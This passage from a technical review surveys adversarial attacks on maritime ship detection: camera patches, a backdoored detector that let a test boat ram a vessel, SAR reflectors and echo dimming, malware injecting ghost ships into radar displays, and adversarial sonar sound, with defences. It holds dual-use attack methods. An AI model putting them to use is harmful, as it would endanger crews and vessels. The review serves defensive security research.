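The attacker chooses L*, a version of the detector's loss, according to whether the aim is to hide, relabel or invent ships. With α set to 2, each step changes a pixel's brightness by two levels on a 255-step scale, and the clip keeps the total change within eight levels, or about 3%. The researchers used only the version that invents ships, so their results don't show how well hiding transfers.

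Researchers trained six YOLO models on each of seven combinations of three public maritime datasets, producing 42 detectors. They used each one to generate attacks on all 42, including itself, for 1,764 attacks in all. The white-box attacks, in which a detector attacked itself, were generally the strongest. Across all attacks, the attacked detectors lost an average of 8.6% of their mean average precision when a cut-down version of YOLOv3 generated the attack, and 10.9% when YOLOv8 did.

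In 432 of the attacks, the substitute and the victim shared no training images. In these attacks, substitutes trained on a single dataset lowered the victim's score by only 2.2%, 6.4% or 7.4% on average, depending on the dataset. Even with a 7.4% drop, a detector that scored 90% before the attack would still score about 83%. The attacker's choice of YOLO model also made no significant difference in these attacks. An attacker therefore probably gains more from having the developer's training images than from guessing the right version of YOLO. This matters at sea because few maritime datasets are public, and many developers are likely to use the same ones.

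However, the average precision scores may understate the harm. This metric is calculated from detections ranked by confidence, so false ships hardly lower it if they have lower confidence than the real ones. An operator would still see every false ship above the confidence threshold.

### Defending against altered image files

Some attacks change an image's pixels after it leaves the camera and before it reaches the detector. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) tested such attacks on the collision-avoidance software of an uncrewed surface vessel at the University of Plymouth in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*. The attacks lowered the confidence for a boat from 0.82 to below the threshold of 0.3. Changing a single pixel worked poorly, and changing 50 had limited success.

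They considered such attacks unlikely in practice. Anyone with that much access to the boat could probably take over its steering computer by simpler means. A camera running at 60 frames a second also leaves only about 17 milliseconds to compute each change. Satellite images may be more exposed, because they pass through ground stations and suppliers before anyone analyses them.

The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developer adds altered images with correct labels to the training set. *RAFS-Net* (2025), published in the *Journal of Marine Science and Engineering*, tested this on networks that sort photographs into five ship types: cargo ships, carriers, cruise ships, military ships and tankers. These networks are classifiers, so the results provide little evidence about detecting ships. The table gives the accuracy of four of the networks before and after adversarial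 training.

| Network | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 90.4% → 94.6% | 71.6% → 82.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.1% → 94.2% | 65.1% → 73.5% |
| DenseNet-169 | 92.0% → 93.9% | 71.3% → 72.8% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 92.3% → 86.4% | 74.0% → 74.9% |

Two of the eleven networks tested never learned the task and stayed at 21.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing among five types. The other nine improved on altered images by 1 to 21 percentage points. On normal images, six of the nine improved, one stayed the same and two got worse.

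Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on normal images somewhat, so the six improvements are surprising. The networks were trained from scratch on only about 6,600 photographs, so the altered copies may have helped by serving as extra training data. Both networks that got worse belong to the MobileNet family, designed for phones and other small computers, and a small boat may well need a network of that kind.

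The gains on altered images also come from an easy test. *RAFS-Net* used a ready-made set of altered photographs, whereas a white-box attacker would compute new ones against the retrained network. In one series of tests, accuracy peaked when the training images were altered moderately and fell when stronger changes distorted the ships. A detector that learns to ignore small changes may also miss distant boats, which appear as small changes in a few pixels. *RAFS-Net* could not measure this risk.

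An attacker can also plant altered images in the developer's training set, a form of poisoning described in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of YOLOv5 to Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

Compressing the image before detection is a defence that takes less computation. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards the finest variation in each, which tends to contain much of the adversarial noise. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust cite tests on small photographs and traffic signs in which compression made attacks less successful.

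Compression could harm detection much more at sea. In NavEYE's camera, a 10-metre boat one nautical mile away is only about as long as one JPEG block, so strong compression could smooth away the boat along with the noise. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels across has a similar effect, leaving the same boat about three pixels long. An attacker who expects compression can also include it in the calculation and look for a change that survives it.

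A monitor avoids this drawback because it leaves the image alone and only raises an alarm if the image appears altered. Bouhlal and Brust, of the German Aerospace Center, built monitors for a model that marks ships in satellite images. One type used image statistics, such as measures of texture and fine detail. Against the one-step attack, it caught 2,994 of 3,000 altered images and wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 normal ones. Monitors that used the computer's temperature, power draw and processor load did no better than chance.

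Bouhlal and Brust obtained the near-perfect result with a separate monitor for each attack, trained and tested only on that attack. This is a serious limitation because an attacker could choose a method that the monitor wasn't trained to detect. None of the attacks was a patch, and several were plain noise or blur. A monitor that reliably flags blur may well raise false alarms in haze or when there is spray on the lens.

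False alarms are a problem even in clear weather. Fourteen in 3,000 images is under half a percent, but at that rate a ship's camera running at 60 frames a second would produce about 17 false alarms a minute. A developer could require several detections in a row before the system alerts anyone, though this would help less with a lasting cause such as haze.

### Making a pattern that survives the sea

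A printed patch has to work in every frame despite changes in distance, angle, light and spray. Distance alone removes most of the pattern. In NavEYE's camera, a panel two metres wide and one metre high covers about 16 by 8 pixels at 200 metres and 6 by 3 at 500 metres. At one nautical mile it is less than two pixels wide. Details 10 centimetres across are smaller than a pixel at 200 metres, so they blur together. If the boat turns so that the camera views the panel at 60 degrees from straight on, the panel looks half as wide.

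The usual answer is to optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once. Walter and colleagues give the general form of this method. Adapted to hiding a ship, it looks for the patch P that minimises

E[ max S(A(P, x, l, t), b) ]

A places the patch on image x at location l and applies a transformation t, such as resizing or rotation. S is the confidence score of box b, and the maximum is over all boxes. Because the calculation always targets the highest-scoring box, it gradually lowers the scores of all the boxes. E is the average over images, locations and transformations.

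Suppose a detector reports a boat when its highest score for the boat is above 0.3. With one pattern on the boat, that score is 0.05 in a calm close-up, 0.75 at a distance and 0.70 in glare. With another, it is 0.25, 0.28 and 0.27. An attacker who optimised for the close-up alone would choose the first pattern, even though it hides the boat only in that view. The second pattern has a lower average score, about 0.27 compared with 0.50, and hides the boat in all three views.

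Averaging can only prepare a pattern for conditions the attacker thought to simulate. Rain and blur are fairly easy to simulate, but a low sun reflecting off wet paint or a salt crust on the lens is harder. A pattern that has to work in more conditions is also usually weaker in each of them.

### Patches in overhead images

The best measurements of patches on ships come from *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, which used HRSC2016, a public collection of 1,061 overhead images. The researchers trained three sizes of YOLOv5 on it and optimised a patch for each with full knowledge of the model. Their method also penalised both colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

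Each detector found 99% of the ships without a patch, but only 36% to 44% with the patch. Patches of random noise lowered the share only to 90–93%, so most of the drop came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the ship. A patch built for one detector succeeded on between 31% and 50% of the ships when used against another. This was an easy test of transfer, however, because all three detectors shared an architecture and a training set.

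Unlike earlier methods, this one simulates bad conditions only in the area around each ship. Earlier methods darken, brighten, blur or add rain to the whole image, which can confuse the detector for reasons unrelated to the patch. For the largest detector, the success rate rose from 42% with no simulation to 54%. It barely changed for the other two, so the benefit may depend on the model.

The attack was entirely digital, and the researchers removed objects that covered less than 0.05% of the image. They found the attack less effective than similar attacks on everyday photographs, which they attributed to the small size of the patch relative to a ship. A physical patch would have to be very coarse. If each pixel of a satellite image covers one metre, each element of the pattern has to be at least a metre wide on the deck.

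A patch that fools a detector can also reveal the ship. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, built 24 patches to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans in overhead images. On average, the patches were 24% more detectable than the vehicles they were meant to hide. An analyst could therefore train a second detector to find patches and treat each one as a sign that someone is hiding something.

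Other proposed defences add "patch" to the classes the detector recognises, or find the patch and erase it before detection. At sea, they could mistake flags, hull lettering or stacks of coloured containers for patches, and erasing too much of the image could remove part of a small boat.

### Sea trials with an uncrewed boat

The Plymouth tests took place outside the laboratory. The main vessel, *Bauza*, is an experimental USV of the Royal Navy and the University of Plymouth. An operator normally steers it remotely, but if the link fails, a program takes over and runs a YOLOv8 detector on images from the front camera. The boat stops and waits if the detector finds any object, and otherwise continues its mission. An attack that hides a ship from the detector could therefore cause a collision, while one that makes it detect a nonexistent ship would only delay the boat.

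Walter and colleagues ran tests in Plymouth Sound, during a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory. For the riskier trials, they put the same model on a much smaller boat, *Yellow Tin*, and controlled the throttle manually. They had planted a backdoor in the detector through its training data so that it would not recognise a vessel carrying a multicoloured panel. The boat behaved normally until the panel came into view, then ran into the vessel.

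The trial shows that a coloured panel can affect a detector through a real camera on moving water, but this detector had learned to respond to that panel. Finding a pattern that fools a detector nobody has tampered with is much harder, so the collision is weak evidence that an ordinary adversarial patch would work.

The trials' findings about sea conditions are more widely useful. The sun's position was a key factor, and the attack was steadier with the light behind the boat. The panels ranged from A4 sheets to PVC sheets of two metres by one, and the larger ones worked from further away. Bright panels worked from further away than those in marine camouflage colours, which is a drawback for an attacker who also wants to avoid being noticed by people. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the attack and normal detection. The researchers gave no success rates or distances,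 and left a systematic study of these factors to later work.

Walter and colleagues made a true adversarial patch but only added it to an image digitally. Their software needed no knowledge of the model's internals. It recombined and altered a population of 20 patterns over 100 generations, using the detector's scores to select the best. The final pattern hid a vessel from the detector when placed on the vessel's wheelhouse. The original image showed rain, waves and difficult light, and the detector's confidence was only 0.57, so the patch had to lower it by less than it would have on a clear day. The researchers still considered physical patches one of the most likely attacks on the boat, because an attacker can design them without access to the boat.

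An earlier paper from the group, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), also reported that several attacks worked on real autonomous vessels but that their effects differed from those in the laboratory. The group later turned to defences that combine several inputs in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025).

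### From dazzle paint to painted hulls

Navies have painted ships to mislead observers for more than a century. In the First World War, the Allies painted ships with bold geometric shapes, called *dazzle*, to make it harder for a submarine commander to judge a ship's course and speed. Adversarial camouflage uses a similar idea to mislead software.

Aurdal and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment published one of the first studies, *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, in 2019. They added patterned patches to images of frigates, which caused a classifier to label the frigates as civilian ships. In follow-up work, the group found that the patches became less effective as image quality fell, and that simulating this drop in quality while optimising the patches helped.

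By 2022 the idea of fooling detectors with optimised patterns had appeared in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) addressed the problem that people can easily spot most such patterns. Researchers have since tested coloured panels, small boats and edited images, but there seems to be no public trial of an optimised pattern on a full-size warship.

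The closest evidence comes from *When appearance and motion disagree*, in which printable hull patches made with full knowledge of the detector hid a small USV in about one image in five and never gave it a harmless label. That hiding rate is well below the 49–58% success rate in overhead images. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but both limited the patch to printable colours, so that restriction alone doesn't explain the gap.

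An attack's success rate on single images also overstates a ship's chance of passing unnoticed. Suppose a pattern hides a ship in half of all images, and a coastal camera takes five images of it from different angles. If the results were independent, the ship would go undetected in all five about 3% of the time. Successive video frames are very similar, so the true figure would be higher, but probably well below half. A satellite may take only one image in several days, which makes satellite detection the better target for this kind of attack.

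A large hull has more room for a pattern than a small boat, but distance still limits how much of the pattern a camera can capture. A 150-metre frigate five nautical miles away is only about 25 pixels long in NavEYE's camera image. A telephoto lens would show more of the pattern, but also more of the guns and masts that identify a warship to a human observer.

The navy would also have to choose a paint pattern without knowing which detectors the ship will meet, and the transfer results suggest that the pattern would lose much of its effect on a detector it wasn't designed to fool. Repainting a frigate takes time in port, whereas an opponent who has photographed the new pattern can retrain the detector on those pictures while the ship is still at sea.

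## How can radar and sonar be deceived?

Radar and sonar record radio waves and sound instead of light, so painting an object does little to deceive them. An attacker has to change either the waves that reach the sensor or the data that leaves it. False data has worked against a real ship's radar display in a laboratory. Researchers have also fooled models that recognise targets in SAR images and in recordings of ships' noise, but only by simulating the attack or editing stored data. Older methods, such as floating reflectors and noise-making decoys, don't rely on a weakness in a neural network and have a much longer record.

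### Why an attacker can't simply edit a radar image

The delay of a radar echo gives the distance to an object, but a single echo gives only a rough direction. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) locates the object more precisely by combining echoes received at many positions. An aircraft or satellite sends pulses along its path, and software calculates how the distance to each point on the surface should have changed from one pulse to the next. The software then lines up the echoes to match that change and adds them. Echoes from an object at that point reinforce one another, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel out.

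A sharper image needs a longer path:

L = λ·R / (2·ρ)

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2026) simulated an airborne radar with a wavelength of about 3 centimetres that can show details of about 0.3 metres along the direction of flight from 5 kilometres away. To do this, the radar must collect echoes over a path of about 260 metres. At the simulated speed and pulse rate, it sends roughly 6,000 pulses along the way.

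Each pixel in the image combines thousands of echoes. An attacker with access to the image file can change pixels as in any photograph, but an attacker at sea can only change the echoes. A false bright spot looks sharp only if its echoes change from pulse to pulse as a real object's would. A metal reflector produces these changes automatically because it is a real object, while a transmitter has to imitate them.

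SAR is easier to attack than a camera in one respect. People find SAR images hard to read, so they are more likely to rely on software, and an attacker has less need to make changes to the images look natural.

### Reflectors that confuse a classifier

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles and send radar waves back towards their source. Sailors fit them to small boats so that ships can see them. Lemeire and colleagues looked for arrangements of reflectors, on and around a vehicle, that would make a model name the wrong type of vehicle. Their search maximises

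(1/N) · Σₙ L( f( O(S, aₙ) + O(P, aₙ) ), y )

S is the original scene, P the set of reflectors and aₙ one of N viewing directions. O turns a scene into a radar image, f is the model, y the correct vehicle type and L the loss. Adding the two images is a fair approximation because SAR processing is linear. The attack averages over directions because the attacker doesn't know which direction the radar will image the scene from, just as an attack with a printed patch averages over views. Earlier simulated attacks assumed the attacker knew this direction.

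With four reflectors, the model misclassified on average 69.1% of the images that it had classified correctly without them. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. Four randomly arranged reflectors caused errors only 7.4% of the time, so extra bright spots alone explain little of the effect. When the attacker knew the exact viewing direction, a single reflector succeeded in up to 99.2% of cases, though the researchers tested each of these arrangements only on the image they had designed it for.

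Some arrangements also fooled models they were not designed for. Those designed for the main model fooled a second model, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, but most other pairings had lower success rates. All five models were trained on the same set of images, which makes this an easy test of transfer.

The targets were land vehicles, not ships. The images came from a 1990s US military collection of ten vehicle types, including tanks and trucks, and the researchers added the reflectors' echoes by computer. Their simulation left out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, and cases where the vehicle would block the radar's view of a reflector. It also assumed that the attacker knew the radar's specifications and could position each reflector precisely. Lemeire and colleagues found no physical demonstration of any such attack on SAR in the literature.

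Using reflectors to disguise a ship would be harder still. Sentinel-1's usual images of the sea have pixels about 10 metres wide, more than 30 times as wide as those in the vehicle images, so reflectors a few metres apart would merge into one spot. A ship also rolls, which changes where each reflector points. Finally, reflectors mostly add brightness, the signal used to find dark vessels, so they would probably make a warship easier to find even if they got it labelled as a tanker.

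### Dimming a ship's echo

To hide ships, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, made them darker instead of adding bright spots. They optimised a pattern with full knowledge of a YOLOv5 detector and subtracted it from the pixels around each ship. They limited the pattern's strength according to the brightness of the pixels it covered, so that the result would look natural.

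Researchers tested a patch attack on 100 images from a public collection of synthetic aperture radar images of ships. The share of ships the detector missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from about four to about 102 per hundred images. The detector's mean average precision fell from 97.9% to 37.2%, whereas the best of three older patch methods lowered it to 64.0%. This comparison favors the new method because the researchers placed their own patch on the ships and the older patches at random.

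The attack took place entirely in image files, despite the title. Zhang and colleagues envisage a jammer that would produce the same effect physically:

x = I(s_r + s_j)

Here s_r is the echo from the scene, s_j is the jammer's signal, I is the processing that forms the image, and x is the resulting image. The jammer's signal adds to the ship's echo, so ordinary jamming makes the area brighter or noisier. Darkening the ship is harder because the jammer has to align the peaks of its wave with the troughs of the echo.

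Cancelling a ship's radar echo is extremely difficult. Sentinel-1 uses a wavelength of about 5.6 centimetres, so cancelling 90% of an echo's amplitude would require the cancelling signal to line up with the echo to within about 0.9 millimetres. A ship rolling in a swell moves much more than that while the satellite collects its echoes. A large ship also returns echoes from many parts of its hull and deck, each with its own timing. Crude interference is much easier, and powerful military radars on the ground already leave bright stripes across some Sentinel-1 images. But an analyst who sees a stripe will know that something is wrong, and this attack is meant to go unnoticed.

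### Explanations and votes as a defence

In *Advancing Radar Cybersecurity*, Oveis, Meucci and colleagues tested whether an analyst could catch an altered image by examining why the model gave its answer. They used LIME, a method that hides different parts of an image, records how the model's answer changes, and highlights the parts that mattered most. If a model classified a ship as a tanker because of a patch of empty sea, the highlighted area should reveal the mistake.

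The researchers trained a model to tell bulk carriers, container ships and tankers apart in Sentinel-1 images, then attacked it with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. As the attack grew stronger, both the model's labels and the explanations for them changed. The model labelled one image correctly at first, gave it a wrong label under a slightly stronger attack, and gave it a different wrong label under a still stronger one. An explanation shows what the model reacted to, which the attacker can control. Oveis and colleagues warn that an attacker could steer LIME towards irrelevant parts of the image and so give the analyst false confidence.

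Their other defence used three further models, which voted on each image. The majority vote was clearly more accurate than the original model as the attack grew stronger. The researchers also tried discarding images on which too few models agreed. Requiring two models to agree discarded 3 to 5% of the images. Requiring all three to agree gave the highest accuracy but discarded far more, which the researchers considered unacceptable in practice.

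Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. If each of three models were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority would be wrong in at most about 10% of cases. Oveis and colleagues computed every altered image against the original model, not against the three that voted. Their experiment shows that an attack on one model transfers poorly to the others, but an attacker who knew about the vote could optimise the images against all three at once. The test was also small, with 360 images that the original model had classified correctly.

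### Decoys and false echoes against ship and coastal radar

Radar on a ship or on the coast shows little of an object's shape, so a decoy often needs only to return a strong echo from the right place. The echo from a corner reflector grows with the fourth power of its size, so a reflector twice as wide returns 16 times as much energy, and even a fairly small one can look like a ship on radar.

Militaries have used this idea since the Second World War. On the night before the Normandy landings in 1944, British bombers flew precisely timed circuits over the Channel and dropped strips of metal foil, while small boats below towed balloons fitted with reflectors. The aim was to make German coastal radar show two invasion fleets heading for other parts of the French coast. The operation took two bomber squadrons and weeks of practice. Navies still carry foil and inflatable floating reflectors,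 mainly to draw radar-guided missiles away from ships.

A floating reflector is less convincing to an observer who can watch it for a while than to a missile, which has only seconds to select a target. The reflector drifts with the wind and current, so a tracker will soon show a "ship" moving at one knot in no particular direction. Towing the reflector solves this, but the attacker then needs a boat. A camera would also expose it at close range.

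A transmitter can create a false echo by picking up the radar's pulse and sending back a delayed copy. Each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance, so a copy delayed by 10 microseconds looks like an object 1.5 kilometres behind the transmitter. But a ship's radar antenna rotates and receives mainly from one narrow direction at a time. Most false echoes from one transmitter therefore appear in a line along the transmitter's bearing, which may look odd to an experienced watchkeeper. An attacker who wants false ships all around the victim needs more power, more precise timing or several transmitters.

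Attacks on radar were long limited to military targets, but cyberattacks now threaten civil radar too, according to *Demo* (2024), which describes a laboratory for testing the security of ships' radars.

### False data between antenna and display

On a modern ship, the radar's antenna unit turns echoes into digital messages and sends them over a network to the display on the bridge. In *Network Attacks Against Marine Radar Systems*, Wolsing, Saillard and colleagues compared eight message formats from three manufacturers and found that none authenticated the messages. A display therefore can't distinguish the antenna's messages from those sent by another computer on the same network.

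An attacker who controls such a computer can do more than a jammer or a reflector could. Wolsing and colleagues list ways to add, remove or move single objects and to rotate, shift or rescale the whole picture. Rescaling makes every distance wrong, and rotating gives other ships false bearings. Moving an object slightly is harder to notice than removing it, because a watchkeeper looking out of the window still sees roughly what the radar shows. The researchers carried out such attacks in a simulation and published the recordings so that others could develop defences.

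In the most realistic experiment, described in *Attacking (and Defending) the Maritime Radar System*, Longo, Russo and colleagues (2023) connected a widely used commercial radar display to a simulated antenna and simulated ships. They ran their own malware on another computer in the same network. The malware tracked the ship's position and the surrounding traffic by reading the network's unencrypted messages, so it could time its attack without outside communication.

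They ran 25 trials of each of three attacks:

- The first corrupted the picture, so that the radar lost track of ships or gave them impossible speeds.
- The second added a ghost ship that appeared to be on a collision course, which could lead an officer to turn away from nothing.
- The third hid a real ship that the victim was overtaking and showed it moving out of the way, which could lead an officer to hold a dangerous course.

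All 75 trials succeeded. In the last two attacks, the false ship's course was within one degree of the intended course in 58% of trials and always within ten degrees. The false messages amounted to at most about 1.1% of normal radar traffic. The malware also sent matching AIS reports, so a watchkeeper who compared radar with AIS would have found no discrepancy.

The attack required malware to be on the bridge network already, and the researchers assumed a well-resourced attacker who could get it there during maintenance, through a supplier or on a USB stick. The trials measured what the display's tracking function calculated and did not test whether an officer would have believed it. In clear weather, an officer could look out and see that the ghost ship wasn't there, but nobody could make that check in fog or on a USV steered by radar.

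Longo and colleagues also built a detector that requires no changes to the ship's equipment. It monitors network traffic to learn how the antenna normally behaves. A real antenna turns at a steady speed and numbers its messages in order, so extra messages disrupt this pattern. The detector recognised all three attacks with high accuracy. However, it reads only the description at the start of each message, not the echoes that follow. An attacker who could intercept genuine messages and change only the echoes, as Wolsing and colleagues assume, might leave the pattern intact.

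Other work suggests the threat extends beyond the laboratory. Longo and colleagues cite a report that a security consultancy entered a ship's network from the internet in 2017 and deleted targets from its radar display, but the report gives no technical details. Lund, Hareide and Jøsok demonstrated an attack on a navigation system aboard an actual vessel, though they targeted the electronic chart, not the radar. Basels (2025) set out to study network attacks on a mock container ship bridge ashore, built from real marine equipment.

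### How software recognises a ship by its noise

A hydrophone records pressure over time, which is hard to interpret directly. Software usually converts the recording s into a *spectrogram*, a picture of how much sound there is at each frequency and moment:

ŝ = 10·log₁₀|F(s)|²

F cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices and measures the strength of each frequency in every slice. The logarithm expresses the result in decibels. Machinery and propellers produce steady tones, which appear as lines across the picture. For example, a four-bladed propeller that turns twice a second produces a tone at 8 hertz and weaker ones at multiples of 8. Waves and rain spread their energy over many frequencies and appear as a diffuse haze.

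Once sound has been converted into an image, a developer can classify it with the same kinds of neural network used for photographs. The network learns which patterns of lines and background correspond to tugs, tankers or passenger ships. Like photograph classifiers, it can be fooled by small, calculated changes to its input.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, measured that weakness on real recordings cut into five-second pieces. They trained four networks to sort the sounds into four groups of ships and background noise, and all four were right more than 90% of the time. They then altered the spectrograms with full knowledge of each network, using either the one-step recipe or a stronger version that repeats it in small steps. The table shows the accuracy after weak and strong versions of the repeated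 attack.

| Network | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 83.8% | 6.9% |
| DenseNet | 53.1% | 2.8% |
| STM | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| UATRT | 8.1% | 0% |

Three of the four networks ended up far less accurate than random guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time with five classes. The strong attack added only about 1 to 2.5% of the signal's power, and the researchers could barely see the difference in the spectrograms. UATRT, the most accurate network before the attack, was also the most vulnerable to it, so accuracy on normal recordings is a poor guide to how well a sonar model will resist an attack.

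Feng and colleagues found that a more compressed description of the sound, known as MFCC, made weaker attacks less effective. Compression probably discards part of the attacker's change. The networks still failed under stronger attacks.

The experiment tested directly edited spectrograms without converting them back into sound. An attacker at sea would have to find a sound that produces the same changes. Sometimes no such sound exists, because neighbouring slices of a recording overlap and a sound that changes one slice also changes the next.

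Other sonar models work on images instead of noise. Side-scan sonar, which navies use to search the seabed for mines, sends out sound and builds an image from the echoes. *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) presents an attack designed for these images. To work outside the image file, the attack would have to change the echoes, as a SAR attack would. Mine designers already have the simpler option of shaping a mine like a rock.

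Printed patterns that deceive cameras above water could in principle deceive underwater cameras too, but they would have to work in worse conditions. Water absorbs red light within the first few metres and blurs fine detail, so a pattern's colours and shapes look different as depth and distance change.

### Can adversarial sound survive the sea?

*Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) accounts for how sound travels through water. In its simulation, a submarine emits a tone, and a loudspeaker about 8 metres away emits a second sound. Both sounds travel some 70 to 80 metres to a hydrophone, and a neural network analyses the resulting spectrogram. The loudspeaker can alter the spectrogram only by adding a sound, which spreads according to the wave equation and mixes with the submarine's tone at the hydrophone.

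The researchers looked for the sound that would most increase a network's error after travelling through the water. Before the attack, three networks recognised 96 to 98% of the test signals correctly. The attack reversed all the correct answers from two networks and all but one from the third. In one example, the added sound was about ten times weaker than the submarine's, yet it cut the network's confidence that a submarine was present from 99.0% to 0.01%.

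These figures come from a very simple simulation. The water was a flat square 100 metres across with no surface or seabed, and nothing moved. A pure tone at or below 400 hertz counted as a submarine and any higher tone as harmless, so the networks had learned a much cruder distinction than a real sonar model would need.

An even greater limitation is that Bassett and colleagues computed a new sound for each test signal, knowing the random background noise that the hydrophone had picked up. A real attacker has to play the sound before knowing what that noise will be. The researchers suggest looking for a single sound that works against any noise, but leave this to future work.

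Real water would also disturb the signal on its way. *A Novel Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition Method Based on MFCC and RACNN* lists three causes: conditions that change over time and from place to place, sound that arrives by several paths, and shifts in frequency due to motion. A few numbers illustrate how much these can matter:

- At the simulated speed of sound, 1,525 metres per second, a 260-hertz tone has a wavelength of 5.9 metres. If the submarine or the loudspeaker moves so that one path grows 2.9 metres longer than planned, a sound meant to cancel part of that tone will strengthen it instead.
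- Suppose that a source and a hydrophone are both 50 metres deep and a kilometre apart. Sound that bounces off the surface travels 5 metres further than sound that goes straight, so the hydrophone receives a second copy about 3 milliseconds late.
- A wave that raises the surface by one metre lengthens that second path by another 20 centimetres. At 3,000 hertz this is about 40% of a wavelength, so the way the two copies combine keeps changing.

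An attacker could try to allow for this by optimising the sound over many simulated journeys, as is done with printed patches, but it would then probably have to be louder.

Experiments in air give some reason not to dismiss the idea. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) reports attacks on sound classifiers that still worked after being played through a consumer loudspeaker outdoors and re-recorded with a phone. Some also worked against a different model. But a short path through air differs greatly from kilometres of moving water, and the attacker in that experiment controlled the whole sound, whereas a submarine can only add to the noise it already makes.

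### Conventional acoustic decoys

Navies have long used sound to mislead sonar, and their methods require no knowledge of neural networks. Surface ships tow decoys that make ship-like noise to draw torpedoes away. Submarines can release devices that imitate their noise or return a strong echo to an active sonar. Simpler devices raise the background noise. In the passive sonar equation, raising the background noise by 10 decibels shortens the detection range as much as making the submarine 10 decibels quieter.

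An adversarial sound can be faint, but it has to match a particular model and arrive with the right timing. A decoy doesn't depend on the model or on exact timing, but it has to be loud enough to attract attention. A human operator who hears it can therefore tell that a vessel is present, even if the decoy conceals its location. Revealing this is acceptable for a ship already under attack, but much less so for a submarine trying to pass unnoticed.

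Adversarial sound and decoys call for different defences. Retraining a network on altered spectrograms may help against adversarial sound, but probably not against a decoy that plays back a good recording of a submarine. Detecting the decoy requires other evidence, such as how it moves or whether its echo is long enough to come from a submarine's hull.

### Which evidence is most realistic?

The experiments on computer models and radar data differ mainly in which parts were real:

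| Attack | Real parts | Simulated or edited parts | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectors against SAR | Radar images of land vehicles | The reflectors and their echoes | Access to a similar model; precise placement |
| Dimming against SAR | Radar images of ships | The dimming of the pixels | Knowledge of a similar detector; a way to cancel echoes |
| False data against ship radar | The display and its tracking function | The antenna and all the ships | Malware on the bridge network |
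| Altered spectrograms | Recordings of ships | The change to the spectrogram | Full knowledge of the model; a way to produce the change |
| Added sound near a submarine | None | The sounds, the water and the noise | Full knowledge of the model, the hydrophone's position and the noise |

The evidence is most convincing for the attack on ship radar, because a commercial product accepted the false data and acted on it. This is also the only attack in the table that doesn't involve a neural network. It exploits unauthenticated messages, so the remedy is to authenticate them rather than to improve a detection model.

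The SAR reflector study combined real images with a physical model of how reflectors behave. An outdoor test seems feasible, since engineers already use corner reflectors to calibrate radar satellites. The SAR dimming attack involved actual ships, but moving from pixel changes to a working jammer would be much harder than testing reflectors outdoors.

The sonar evidence is the least realistic. Feng and colleagues used real ships but did not include the sound's travel through water, while Bassett and colleagues simulated that travel but used a tone in place of the submarine. A more informative test would play an adversarial sound beside a moving vessel and check whether the model still gives the wrong answer when the hydrophone is several kilometres away.

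## Why is marine training data scarce, and what risks follow?

Several of the experiments described so far used only a few hundred images of ships, or none at all. Developers of maritime detectors face the same shortage. Recording at sea is expensive, navies keep their ships' signatures secret, and many labels come from AIS, which is sometimes wrong. The shortage is also a security problem because a detector tends to be weakest on vessels that are rare in its training data, and developers without enough data of their own have to rely on images and models from third parties.

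### Why the data is hard to collect

A camera on a boat may film empty water for hours, while one on a car films hundreds of other vehicles on an ordinary commute. The boat also needs fuel, a crew and decent weather. Satellite images are mostly empty too. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) was by far the largest labelled collection of SAR images of ships when it was published, but the boxes around its ships and offshore structures cover only 0.005% of the pixels.

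Bad weather is especially rare in the data because crews avoid going out in it. Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023) collected images of lakes, rivers and seas in *LaRS* to test obstacle detection. They filmed 494 sequences themselves and, to fill gaps in older datasets, searched public videos for phrases such as "boat ride in the rain". The models they tested did worst in rain, with dirty lenses, and among plants or debris. They also did much worse at night than by day.

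Warships are missing from training data because of secrecy, since a navy that published recordings of its submarines would help other navies recognise them. Overhead photographs are the main exception, because anyone can buy a satellite image of a naval port, but even these are few. According to Paolo and colleagues, HRSC2016, the source of the images in the overhead patch experiment, contains only 2,976 vessels in 22 classes, or about 135 per class on average.

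Examples of hostile behaviour are probably the hardest training data to collect, because incidents such as cable attacks are rare. *AI in maritime security* warns that a model trained mostly on normal traffic can become biased towards classifying everything as normal.

Someone also has to label the ships in each image, and even professionals make many mistakes. Žust and colleagues hired a labelling company, then compared its labels with the output of trained models and found errors in 210 images. When they checked every moving obstacle by hand, they corrected about 3,600 more errors.

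SAR images are harder to label by eye, because a ship is only a few bright pixels and can look like a rock. AIS labels also contain errors, because some reports are false and others get matched to the wrong ship. Paolo and colleagues therefore used both AIS-based software and human analysts. Of their 243,018 labels, 39.1% came from both, 33.4% from analysts alone and 27.5% from software alone.

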